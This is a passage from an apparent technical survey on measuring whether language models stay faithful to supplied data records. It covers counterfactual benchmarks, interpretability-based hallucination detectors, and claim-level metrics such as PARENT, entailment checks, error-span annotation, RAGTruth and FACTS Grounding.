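This assumes that the changed values are as easy to read as the true ones. The gap is zero if g = 1, because the model always reads the record. It is also zero if m = 0, because a model with nothing useful in memory does no worse when the facts change. A small gap therefore suggests that the model reads the record only if it also does well on the original record.

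### ContraTable

Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, applied this test to tables with a benchmark called ContraTable. They took tables of players, clubs, countries, transfers and games from the football site Transfermarkt. In a second version, they changed facts that a model has probably learned in training, including countries' capitals, clubs' stadiums, and players' citizenship and dates of birth. They swapped values between rows, so that one capital replaced another, and updated linked fields together, but left the transfers and games unchanged.

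The benchmark has 214 matched pairs of questions. Of these, 61 require looking up one row in one table, and 79 require joining tables, for example to find an attribute of a player's country of citizenship. The other 74 require reasoning over time, such as finding the latest transfer before a given date. Every prompt included the rows needed for the answer and an instruction to use only the tables. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then marked each answer and its short explanation as right or wrong. The table shows the percentage correct on the original version and then on the counterfactual one.

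| Model | Lookup | Joins | Reasoning over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98.4 → 100.0 | 94.9 → 88.6 | 94.6 → 89.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100.0 → 100.0 | 94.9 → 84.8 | 77.0 → 58.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4 → 96.7 | 89.9 → 69.6 | 66.2 → 55.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 96.7 → 98.4 | 92.4 → 72.2 | 59.5 → 44.6 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 91.8 → 86.9 | 74.7 → 43.0 | 46.0 → 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.5 → 68.9 | 78.5 → 35.4 | 40.5 → 31.1 |
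| Qwen3.5-2B | 80.3 → 65.6 | 63.3 → 34.2 | 43.2 → 35.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 73.8 → 57.4 | 30.4 → 16.5 | 29.7 → 28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 45.9 → 34.4 | 10.1 → 7.6 | 28.4 → 23.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (not instruction-tuned) | 18.0 → 1.6 | 0.0 → 1.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

The first two are commercial models. The names of the others give their approximate sizes in billions of parameters.

GPT-5.4-Mini's gap grows from 0 points on lookups to 10.1 on joins and 18.9 on reasoning over time. On joins, the gap is 20.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B, 31.6 for Gemma-4-E2B and 43.0 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Wang and Liu conclude that models rely more on memory as the reasoning gets harder. The change from lookups to joins supports this for most of the models, but only GPT-5.4-Mini's gap grows again on reasoning over time. Six of the other models have their widest gap on joins.

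Low original accuracy explains part of this. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has a gap of only 2.5 points on joins, or two questions out of 79, but it got about nine in ten of these questions wrong in either version and so had little accuracy to lose. Its small gap doesn't mean it is more faithful to the tables than GPT-5.4-Mini. Most of the small models answered fewer than half of the original questions about time correctly, so their gaps on those questions are also hard to interpret. Memory probably helps less with questions about time too, since a model may remember a country's capital but is unlikely to remember how many transfers a club made between two dates.

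The gap alone also doesn't prove that memory caused the errors. Wang and Liu read the explanations for answers that had changed and found that many appealed to real-world facts, but they don't report how many. They left two stronger checks for future work. One is to ask the questions without any tables, which would show what each model remembers. The other is to count how often a wrong answer matches the value in the original table. The samples are also small. GPT-5.4-Mini's gap of 18.9 points comes from 14 questions.

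### A much smaller effect when models restate facts

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, expected a similar conflict but found very little. They gave nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download) sets of one to nine triples and asked for a sentence or two expressing all of them. The factual triples came from questions about Czech and Slovak local knowledge. The team made the counterfactual sets by replacing people, places and dates with others of the same type, and the fictional sets by using invented names. The models wrote in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers.

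A judge model, Kimi K3, scored each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the triples. On matched sets, the average score was 0.049 points lower with counterfactual triples than with factual ones, and 0.030 points lower with fictional triples. With counterfactual instead of factual triples, the average fell from 4.94 to 4.92 for the two models above 100 billion parameters, from 4.78 to 4.73 for four medium models, including Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5 9B, and from 3.80 to 3.73 for the three smallest (Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 4 E2B and Tiny Aya 3.35B). The smallest models' averages were low mostly because of the language they had to write in, since they scored 4.70 in English and 1.43 in Upper Sorbian.

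When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview scored the same texts, the counterfactual penalty was 0.177, more than three times as large. The team could compare the judges because its members had scored 540 texts themselves, and later another 108. The table gives the weighted kappa between each judge and the humans, which measures agreement beyond chance and counts larger disagreements more heavily. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

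| Judge | First sample (540 texts) | Second sample (108 texts) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |

The team had refined the judging instructions by running them on DeepSeek with the first sample, which should have favoured DeepSeek. It still agreed least with the humans, and its agreement dropped sharply on texts not used in the tuning. Claude Opus 5 agreed most with them but would have cost too much to run on all 102,492 texts, so the team used Kimi.

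Both judges, Kimi and DeepSeek, also labelled the errors. For the three smallest models, the next table gives the percentage of texts with each kind of error, with Kimi's figure first and DeepSeek's second. The columns show how the writing model had classified the triples when asked.

| Error | Classified as factual | Classified as fictional | Classified as counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language, or triples copied unchanged | 20.6 / 22.3 | 23.7 / 21.9 | 34.6 / 34.3 |
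| Unsupported information added | 3.6 / 13.0 | 12.8 / 15.7 | 7.2 / 15.9 |
| Fact left out | 9.7 / 3.2 | 7.1 / 2.4 | 8.1 / 3.1 |
| Wrong relation between the right entities | 5.2 / 4.7 | 4.1 / 2.8 | 6.1 / 5.0 |
| Relation reversed | 2.9 / 2.9 | 2.6 / 3.2 | 2.9 / 4.1 |
| Wrong entity | 2.1 / 3.7 | 4.7 / 5.7 | 3.4 / 5.1 |

Kimi found unsupported additions twice as often when these models had classified the triples as counterfactual rather than factual, and more than three times as often when they had classified them as fictional. These differences may be due more to the models than to the triples. Tiny Aya classified 78% of its inputs as fictional while Gemma 4 E2B classified 94% as factual, so about four fifths of the texts in the fictional group come from Tiny Aya. DeepSeek also found far more additions than Kimi did in the factual group, so its results differ much less between the groups.

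Memory did sometimes override the input. When the triples dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout (17 billion active parameters) wrote the true year, 1620. Telling the models to treat every triple as authoritative, even if it looked false, changed the average score by only 0.012 points.

### Why the two studies disagree

Kochelka and colleagues asked models to restate triples, while ContraTable's harder questions require several steps of inference. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested whether this difference matters by keeping the facts the same and changing the task. They identified each model's belief about a question, then gave it a passage that either agreed or conflicted with that belief. They tested GPT-5.2 and five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. When the task was to copy out the sentence containing the answer, a conflict made almost no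 difference. When the task was to answer a question using only the passage, every model did worse if the passage conflicted with its belief. GPT-5.2 had the largest gap, about 31 points between passages that agreed with its belief and implausible passages that conflicted with it.

These tests used prose rather than records, but they help answer the question because the answers were multiple-choice or copied sentences, so no judge had to decide whether an implausible answer was acceptable. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) also found that models often relied on memory alone when a problem required several steps from a counterfactual premise. But some small models can fail even when they only have to restate a value. In ContraTable, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost almost 20 points on questions that needed only one row.

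The scoring scales also make the two results look further apart than they are. Kochelka and colleagues instruct the judge to give a 4 to a text with exactly one wrong value. If each additional error with counterfactual triples lowered a text's score by one point, a penalty of 0.049 would mean about five more faulty texts per hundred. If texts were marked only right or wrong, that would be a gap of about 5 percentage points, close to Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's gaps of 6.3 and 5.4 on ContraTable's harder levels. DeepSeek's penalty of 0.177 would become a gap of almost 18 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores by more than one point each, fewer of them would produce the same penalty.

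The judge model may also draw on memorized facts, which could affect its scores. Kimi scored texts higher than the human annotators did, by 0.35 points on factual triples but only 0.16 on counterfactual ones. This 0.19-point gap is almost four times the counterfactual penalty in Kimi's scores, so some or all of the penalty could come from the judge. Subtracting the gap from the penalty wouldn't reliably correct for this, because the team deliberately included many poor texts in the sample that the humans scored.

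ContraTable used only GPT-4o to judge answers. Wang and Liu checked its verdicts by hand but published no agreement figure. In the *Task Matters* study, GPT-4o rejected an answer that matched a passage about treating toothache at home because the passage's advice was dangerous. Its kappa with the human annotators over 50 examples was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans. If GPT-4o also rejected answers that matched the football tables, it would have widened the gaps. This can't have happened often on lookups, the simplest questions, because GPT-4o accepted every counterfactual answer that GPT-5.4-Mini gave to them.

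The two studies also differ in how familiar their facts are. Kochelka and colleagues' three smallest models classified triples as factual, counterfactual or fictional with 33% to 36% accuracy, about the same as random guessing. If a model hasn't memorized when a Czech battle took place, it has no memory to conflict with the record, so its m in the algebra above is close to zero. Many of ContraTable's facts, such as national capitals, are much better known. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the two largest models classified just over half of the triples correctly and still restated the counterfactual ones almost perfectly.

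The difference between restating and reasoning is the best supported of these explanations, because *Task Matters* varied the task directly. Nobody has yet run both tasks on the same tables. Asking ContraTable's models to restate the rows needed for each join would show whether they misread the changed value or read it correctly but then fail to use it in their reasoning.

### When the record has no value to override

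Every test so far concerns a value in the record that conflicts with the model's memory. The student example is different because the record has no value for rents or for the distance to a campus. The model can only use memory to fill that gap, and a counterfactual record can't reveal this because there is no value to change. A model could therefore score perfectly on ContraTable and still generate the claim that rents in Fatih are low.

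In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) tested gaps of this kind in a small pilot of 30 cases, using prose instead of records. Each question had three parts, and in most cases the supplied material covered only some of them. Llama 3.1 8B made unsupported claims on 90% of the parts that the material didn't cover. With a one-sentence instruction to answer only from the material and say when something was missing, the rate fell to 6%. Under a stricter judge, the two rates were 93% and 9%.

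The pilot shows that a small model readily supplies missing information, but not where it gets that information. Mohammadi designed the material to invite false inferences. In one case, the material said that a visa holder pays a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement to healthcare, without specifying the entitlement. A model that replied that healthcare was free for the whole family might have remembered this or guessed it from the wording. ChatMap's verdicts could likewise come from memory or from a habit of giving favourable answers.

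To separate these possibilities, one could instead replace "Fatih" with an invented district name, leave every count unchanged, and ask the tourist question again many times. If the verdicts became less favourable, the model had been using what it remembered about Fatih. If they stayed the same, the verdict more likely came from a habit of answering favourably.

### What researchers have measured inside the models

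Another approach is to look inside the model as it writes for signs that it is using the record or its memory. A model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which each layer updates. Attention heads first bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms the result. Researchers think models store much of their factual knowledge in the feed-forward blocks.

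Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, measured where the attention goes. For each head they calculated

lookback ratio = A(input) / (A(input) + A(new text))

where A is the average attention per token, and the new text is what the model has written so far. They used the ratios from all 1,024 heads of Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, to train a simple classifier that predicts whether a passage is hallucinated. After training on question answering, it had an AUC of 0.85 on news summaries. The AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad passage as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5. On arbitrary stretches of eight tokens, which are closer to what a detector would face in use, the AUC was only 0.66.

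A low lookback ratio doesn't mean that the model is using memory. It means that the model is attending to its own earlier words more than to the input, and for some heads this went with correct passages. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, therefore measured each source separately, again in Llama 2 7B. Their context score compares the hidden state of each new token with those of the input tokens that a head attends to most. Their memory score compares the model's predictions for the next word just before and just after a feed-forward block, so it is high when the block changes the prediction a lot. The detector combines the two:

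hallucination score = α × (memory scores) − β × (context scores)

Of the 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher average context scores in truthful answers than in hallucinated ones, and the later feed-forward blocks had higher memory scores in the hallucinated answers. The detector's AUC was 0.73 on RAGTruth, a collection by Niu and colleagues that includes business descriptions written from data records.

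That figure overstates how well the detector works on data records. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, retested it on each of RAGTruth's three tasks. On data records, its AUC was 0.40 for Llama 2 7B and 0.51 for Llama 3 8B, no better than guessing, but 0.67 for Llama 2 13B. The overall score was high mainly because 86% of Llama 2 7B's answers about data records contained a hallucination, compared with roughly half of its answers on the other tasks. Simply flagging every answer about a data record, without examining it, gave an AUC of 0.71 across the three tasks.

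In the more recent *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) altered the model's hidden state instead of only measuring the model. They took the part of that state that has almost no direct effect on the next word and shuffled it between tokens in four layers of Qwen3-8B. When the passage's answer conflicted with the well-known one, the model preferred the passage's answer in 88% of cases before the change and 22% after it. Its accuracy on factual questions without a passage fell by at most 2 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same change lowered the preference for the passage only from 83% to 65%. So using the input and recalling facts depend on partly separate processes, at least for prose.

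The shuffling increased the probability of the remembered answer, but also of a plausible answer that was neither in the passage nor true. This suggests that a model that loses track of its input may write whatever sounds likely, even when it isn't recalling a fact.

In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) analysed models' finished answers rather than their internals. They asked ten models of 7 to 32 billion parameters about recurring events in 2020 and 2022, with no record in the prompt, and collected 150 answers to each question. A separate program turned each answer into a point in space, placing answers with similar meanings close together. Correct answers generally formed tighter clusters than false ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily until the team used labelled answers to find the direction that best separated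 them.

Ricco and colleagues conclude that hallucination is mainly a failure to retrieve knowledge that the model has. This conclusion follows partly from how they selected questions, because they kept only those that a model had answered correctly several times. The study concerns factuality, and its method could mislead if applied to grounding, because a model that gives every area the same favourable verdict would produce a very tight cluster of answers whatever the record contained.

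## How is grounding measured claim by claim?

A tight cluster of answers or a low attention score may suggest that something is wrong with an answer, but neither identifies the statement at fault. "The area has four pharmacies, so it suits students" contains one statement that the city record supports and one that it doesn't. To separate them, an evaluator checks the answer claim by claim:

1. Split the answer into claims, so that each contains one thing to check.
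2. Find the fields in the record that bear on each claim. A count needs one field, a comparison needs two or more, and some claims have none.
3. Label each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
4. Add up the labels.

If S, C and U are the numbers of supported, contradicted and unsupported claims, then

grounded share = S / (S + C + U)

People can carry out all four steps, and so can a judge, though judges make mistakes of their own.

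### Scoring an answer about the city record

The city record lists 4 pharmacies, 1 restaurant, 1 school, 2 taxi ranks, 198 buildings and 1,516 metres of residential road. As an invented example, suppose a model answers the student question with "The area has four pharmacies and two restaurants. It is mostly residential and quiet, so it suits university students."

| Claim | Relevant fields | Label |
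|---|---|---|
| Four pharmacies | Pharmacies: 4 | Supported |
| Two restaurants | Restaurants: 1 | Contradicted |
| Mostly residential | Residential road: 1,516 m, buildings: 198 | Borderline |
| Quiet | None | Unsupported |
| Suits university students | None that settles it | Unsupported |

The claim "mostly residential" is borderline. All the road in the record is residential, which makes homes likely, but the record doesn't give the uses of the 198 buildings. A strict evaluator calls the claim unsupported and gives the answer a grounded share of 1/5, or 20%. An evaluator who accepts reasonable inferences gives it 2/5, or 40%. Because this choice doubles the score, results from two studies are hard to compare unless both publish their rule for borderline claims.

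The score also depends on how the evaluator splits the answer into claims. "Two restaurants" could count as two claims, that the area has a restaurant (supported) and that the number is two (contradicted). If the evaluator splits the pharmacies the same way, the answer has seven claims, three of them supported, and the strict score for the same text rises from 20% to 43%.

An evaluator scoring several answers must also choose whether to average their grounded shares or pool their claims. Suppose one answer makes a single claim, which is supported, and another makes nine claims, only one of which is supported. The average of the two grounded shares is 56%, but only 20% of the pooled claims (2 of 10) are supported. Averaging gives both answers equal weight, whereas pooling gives more weight to the answer with more claims.

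### Why an answer can score well by saying little

"The area has four pharmacies" has a grounded share of 100%. It is also useless to the student, who asked whether the area would suit them. An evaluator therefore needs a second measure:

coverage = relevant facts that the answer states correctly / relevant facts in the record

Suppose the evaluator decides that four facts in the record matter to a university student: the pharmacies, the restaurant, the taxi ranks and the residential roads. The one-sentence answer covers one of the four, or 25%. The longer answer also covers 25% under the strict rule, because it gets the number of restaurants wrong and omits the taxi ranks.

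The evaluator should choose the relevant facts before reading any answers, because a fluent answer may influence the choice. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) did this for questions about images. Annotators listed facts for each question and marked some as essential. An answer counted as accurate only if it covered the essential facts and contradicted nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro met the coverage requirement more often than GPT-5 (67.7% of answers compared with 59.9%) but avoided contradictions less often (58.8% compared with 64.7%).

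In data-to-text generation, too, a model can make few errors because it leaves things out. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, had models describe five kinds of data, including weather forecasts, ice hockey results and phone specifications. In one comparison, they fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter model on different sets of texts. The version trained on short restaurant descriptions made about as few errors in some of the simpler domains as the version trained on a broader set, but it covered much less of the data.

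For an evaluative question, the verdict needs its own score, because both measures can rise while the verdict remains unsupported. If the invented answer also gave the correct numbers of schools, taxi ranks, buildings and metres of residential road, its strict grounded share would rise from 20% to 5/9, or 56%, and its coverage from 25% to 75%. It would still tell the student, without evidence, that the area suits them.

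### Matching extracted fields

A program can automate the procedure by turning the answer back into fields and comparing them with the record. For example, it might extract "pharmacies: 4" and "restaurants: 2" from the invented answer and find that the second value is wrong.

Claim-by-claim measurement works best where every answer draws on the same list of attributes, as in property listings. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang (2026) built a system that writes persuasive descriptions of homes. The system has a fixed schema of property features and a prompt for extracting them from a description. Yang checked the descriptions for hallucinations automatically and with human raters.

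Field matching can miss hallucinated conclusions entirely, and it checks less of an answer when more of that answer is judgement. The city record has no field for "quiet" or "suits university students", so an extractor limited to the record's fields would drop both claims, and probably "mostly residential" as well. The invented answer would then score 50%, because one of the two remaining claims is correct.

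The extractor can also make mistakes. In 2019 Dhingra and colleagues trained a network to rebuild Wikipedia infoboxes from biographies so they could compare the rebuilt fields with the real ones. Its F-score, which combines the share of extracted fields that were right with the share of real fields it found, was 35.1%. Current models extract fields far better, but an evaluator still has to check the extraction before trusting the comparison.

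A matcher must also compare combinations of fields. Song and colleagues' example outputs include a five-day forecast in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model gives 7.46°C and overcast clouds for 4 January. That reading is in the data, but it is for 6 p.m. on 3 January. A program that only searched the input for "7.46" would accept the claim.

### Overlap with the words in the record

Before language models could act as judges, researchers mostly scored a text by comparing it with one a person had written about the same record. BLEU, the best known of these measures, counts the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that the two texts share. This comparison is a poor test of grounding if the human text contains information that isn't in the record, as most of the biographies in WikiBio do.

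Dhingra and colleagues designed a measure called PARENT to deal with this. An n-gram g in the model's text gets full credit if it also appears in the human text. Otherwise, in the simpler version of PARENT, its credit is

w(g) = (words of g that occur in the record) / (words in g)

Precision combines this credit over all n-grams of one to four words. Recall measures what the model's text includes:

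recall = (recall against the human text)^(1 − λ) × (recall against the record)^λ

A higher λ gives more weight to the record. When PARENT compares the model's text with the human text, it also gives less weight to n-grams in the human text that the record doesn't support, so leaving out an unsupported detail lowers the model's score only slightly. The final score is the F-score of precision and recall.

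The case of the drummer Michael Dahlquist, whose infobox doesn't name his band, shows the difference. Dhingra and colleagues scored three possible sentences about him:

| Ending of the sentence | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|
| "a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead" | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| "a drummer" | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| "a drummer from Seattle, Washington" | 0.73 | 0.84 |

BLEU scores the sentence with the invented band highest because its wording is closest to the human text. PARENT scores that sentence lowest and ranks the sentence that adds a correct birthplace first.

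PARENT's rankings of systems also matched people's rankings more closely than BLEU's did. On biographies, its average correlation with human preferences was 0.84, compared with 0.48 for BLEU. But for two sentences about the same person, its choice matched people's preference only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could help a developer choose between systems, but not decide whether a particular answer was grounded.

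Some of the failures come from the formula for w(g). Suppose the city record is written as "pharmacies: 4, restaurants: 1, taxi ranks: 2" and an answer contains "2 restaurants". Both words occur in the record, so w(g) = 1 and the false claim gets full credit. "Home to many families" gets almost no credit, and neither would a correct paraphrase that shared no words with the record. PARENT also needs a human-written text for every record, which nobody has for open questions such as the student's.

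*ToTTo* (2020) adapts PARENT to tables in which someone has highlighted the cells a sentence should express. Its version gives the extra recall credit only for highlighted cells, so a system can't raise its score by listing irrelevant ones. This is close to the definition of coverage above, with the highlighted cells as the relevant facts.

Similarity to a human text is still a weak measure of grounding for complicated tables. In *SciTables*, Alizade, Kong and Maity (2026) collected 119,000 tables from computer science papers, each with the paragraph that discusses it. They scored models' descriptions of the tables for similarity to the original paragraph and used a judge to score qualities such as factual accuracy and reasoning. The models matched the meaning of the paragraphs well, but they struggled to combine values and stay grounded as the tables became more complex. A claim about a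 complex table, such as "the new method wins on most datasets", may depend on dozens of cells, so finding the relevant ones is a large part of the work. The paragraphs probably also contain explanations that the tables can't support, because their writers knew much more about the experiments than the tables show.

### Entailment between the record and the answer

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. These outcomes correspond to a claim being supported, contradicted or unsupported, but the model is designed for sentences rather than the fields of a data record.

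In *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, Dušek and Kasner solved this with templates. They turned each triple into a short sentence, either with a template written for that type of fact or with the general pattern "The [relation] of [subject] is [object]". They then ran the entailment model, without any further training, in both directions:

- To find omissions, they used the generated text as the premise and each fact in turn as the hypothesis. A fact that the text doesn't imply is missing.
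- To find hallucinations, they used all the facts together as the premise and the whole text as the hypothesis. If the facts don't imply the text, something in it goes beyond them.

In one example, the facts are that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is by the river. The text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The model assigns a probability of 0.97 that the text implies the riverside location, but only 0.04 that it implies Blue Spice is a pub, so the pub fact is counted as omitted. The model also assigns a probability of only 0.11 that the facts imply the text, because the facts include nothing about children.

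On restaurant descriptions, this method agreed with a hand-written checking script on whether there was an error in 93% of texts, and on the type of error in 91%. On the more varied WebNLG texts, it agreed with human ratings on just over 75%. Dušek and Kasner looked at 100 disagreements from each dataset and concluded that their method was right in 45 of the restaurant cases and 42 of the WebNLG cases. These figures date from 2020, and current judges can do the same job without templates.

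The hallucination check gives one result for the whole text, so it cannot count unsupported claims. The invented answer about the city would fail, and so would an answer with one small mistake. To count them, an evaluator can split the answer into claims and test each one as a separate hypothesis, with all the fields as the premise.

The model can also mistake unsupported claims for contradicted ones. The facts about Blue Spice don't establish whether children are welcome, so the claim is unsupported, but the model assigned a probability of 0.72 to contradiction. Dušek and Kasner avoided this problem by treating every result other than implication as an error. Counting contradicted and unsupported claims separately would require solving it.

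The model also rejected ordinary interpretations of a value, such as "cheap" for a price range below £20 and "adult-only" for a restaurant listed as not family-friendly. "Cheap" is a reasonable paraphrase, but "adult-only" goes further than the record, since a restaurant can be unsuitable for families without banning children. The method treats both as errors, so it needs a separate rule about which interpretations to accept.

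The wording of the templates matters too, because a badly worded one could cause a contradicted claim to be labelled unsupported. For example, "The number of restaurants in the area is 1" contradicts "two restaurants", but "The area has a restaurant" does not.

### Marking the words that are wrong

Annotators can also highlight the passages that contain errors, called error spans, and label each with an error type, instead of splitting the answer into claims. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) had human annotators and GPT-4 check texts that models had written from newly collected data. The annotators and GPT-4 each found at least one error in more than 80% of the texts by open models (Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr), which are now several generations old. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) applies the method to summaries of data downloaded for the purpose, because models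 may have seen the texts of published benchmarks in training.

Song and colleagues continued this work in 2026 with the same types of error:

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | The data contradict the passage | "born in 1991", when the data give 1981 |
| Not checkable | The data neither confirm nor refute it | "popular" |
| Misleading | It gives a false impression in its context | "used to be an actor", which suggests that she has died |
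| Other | It has another fault, such as bad style or repetition | "The data comes from a knowledge graph" |

The examples come from the judge's instructions, which use a record of an Indian actor's occupation and date of birth. The word "Indian" is also not checkable, because the record omits her nationality. The word is true, so this rule concerns whether the record supports a claim rather than whether the claim is true.

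"Incorrect" corresponds to contradicted claims and "not checkable" to unsupported ones. "Misleading" has no equivalent among the three claim labels. A description of the city area that mentioned only its restaurant and taxi ranks might suggest a lively place, even though the record supports every claim in it. Checking claims one at a time can therefore miss a false impression that they create together.

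The judge is also instructed not to mark omissions, rounded values, less specific wording or minor spelling differences. In the invented answer, a judge following these rules would probably mark "two", "quiet" and "suits university students". That makes three errors, and the count would be the same if they were spread across a long report instead of a single sentence. It doesn't give the share of claims that are grounded, because nobody has counted the correct ones.

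Song and colleagues asked three researchers on the project to mark 240 texts from four systems. The table shows their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| Type | Which words are wrong | Number of errors in a text | Average errors per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Not checkable | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
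| Misleading | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| Other | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

Annotators agree more about incorrect facts when their annotations are compared by text rather than by word, and more still when they are compared by system. This suggests that many of the disagreements are random and cancel out in an average. Averaging over a system's texts doesn't help for facts that are not checkable, possibly because the annotators applied consistently different standards, with one accepting inferences that another marked as errors. The comparison is rough because it covers only four systems, but it suggests that rankings by unsupported claims are less reliable than rankings by contradicted ones. The annotators did not agree at all on what is misleading.

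Disagreement about the exact boundaries of an error is a smaller difficulty. One annotator may mark "5000 mAh" and another "Li-Ion 5000 mAh" for the same error. But *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports low agreement even when any overlap between two marked passages counted as a match. One human annotator marked 176 errors and another marked 154, and the F-score between them was 0.34. It fell to 0.20 when the error types also had to match.

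### RAGTruth's business descriptions

The largest of these human annotation efforts to use data records is part of RAGTruth, by Niu and colleagues. They gave six models the records of 1,033 restaurants and nightlife businesses from Yelp, a review site. Each record was in JSON, a common format for named fields, with fields such as parking, reservations, outdoor seating, WiFi and music. The input also included up to three customer reviews. They prompted the models to write an objective overview of 100 to 200 words and not to make anything up.

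Annotators marked each hallucinated passage as either conflicting with the input or baseless, meaning nothing in the input supports it. They also marked each hallucination as evident or subtle.

| Class | Input | Model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Reservations: false | The restaurant "takes reservations" |
| Subtle conflict | A review says that the place is always crowded | The restaurant is in "a crowded area" |
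| Evident baseless information | Takeout: true | It offers "takeout and delivery" |
| Subtle baseless information | A review praises the happy hour | The happy hour runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm |

Of the 6,198 descriptions, 68.6% contained at least one hallucination, compared with 29.1% of the same models' answers to everyday questions about supplied passages. All six models date from 2023:

| Model | Descriptions with a hallucination | Marked passages | Marked passages per 100 words | Share of passages due to null values |
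|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26% | 384 | 0.18 | 18% |
| GPT-4 | 28% | 354 | 0.27 | 59% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86% | 1,775 | 1.27 | 13% |
| Llama 2 13B | 95% | 2,803 | 1.53 | 16% |
| Llama 2 70B | 84% | 1,834 | 1.15 | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 93% | 2,140 | 1.51 | 20% |

Newer small models make far fewer errors on some kinds of data. In Song and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.27 errors per short description of a Wikidata entity, but 3.37 per weather forecast. The judge was GPT-5.1 and the data were different, so these results are only roughly comparable with RAGTruth's.

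Whether GPT-4 ranks above GPT-3.5 depends on the measure. GPT-4 has fewer marked passages, but slightly more of its descriptions contain at least one. It also has more marked passages per 100 words, because its texts are shorter.

The treatment of null values matters even more. Passages that treat a null as a "no" make up 17.7% of all marked passages, but 59% of GPT-4's. Without these passages, GPT-4 has 145 marked passages and GPT-3.5 has 315, and GPT-4 also has fewer per 100 words (about 0.11 against 0.15). So the rule for null values decides which model looks more faithful to its records. Niu and colleagues tagged these passages, so other researchers can recount them under a different rule.

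### Rejecting answers that avoid the question

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, addresses the problem of answers that score well by saying little. It has 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use only that document (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*). The benchmark uses documents instead of data records, but its scoring would work for records too.

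Judges first reject answers that don't address the request. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model answers that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The document supports this answer, but it scores zero because it gives no reasons. The judges then check the remaining answers for grounding and fail any with even one ungrounded claim. The benchmark averaged three judges' grounding scores, but rejected an answer as unresponsive only if all three agreed.

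The rule that one bad claim fails the whole answer is much stricter than the grounded share. The invented answer about the city would score 0 instead of 20% or 40%, and it would still score 0 after any amount of correct padding. That suits evaluative questions, where one unsupported verdict can mislead the user however accurate the rest is. But the rule is also harder on longer answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being grounded, independently of the others, an answer with n claims passes with probability

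0.95^n

If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, the chance that every claim in a response is supported is 77% for 5 claims and 36% for 20. Two models that make mistakes at the same rate could therefore get very different scores on whole responses because one of them writes more.

Cheng and colleagues published a second version in 2025. They kept the requests and scoring rules, but replaced the judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revised the instructions for checking grounding. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, because the new judges could change a model's score. In the second version's first results, the top model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 74.2%, failing about a quarter of the requests.

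Neither version tests many conclusions like ChatMap's. Jacovi and colleagues avoided requests that needed mathematics, complex reasoning, expert knowledge or an interpretation of tone. This makes the answers easier to judge but removes many of the questions on which a model is likely to go beyond its source.

### A protocol for "Would this area suit a university student?"

Answering the student question requires a protocol that handles verdicts and specifies which inferences are acceptable. The protocol below combines parts of the methods above, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

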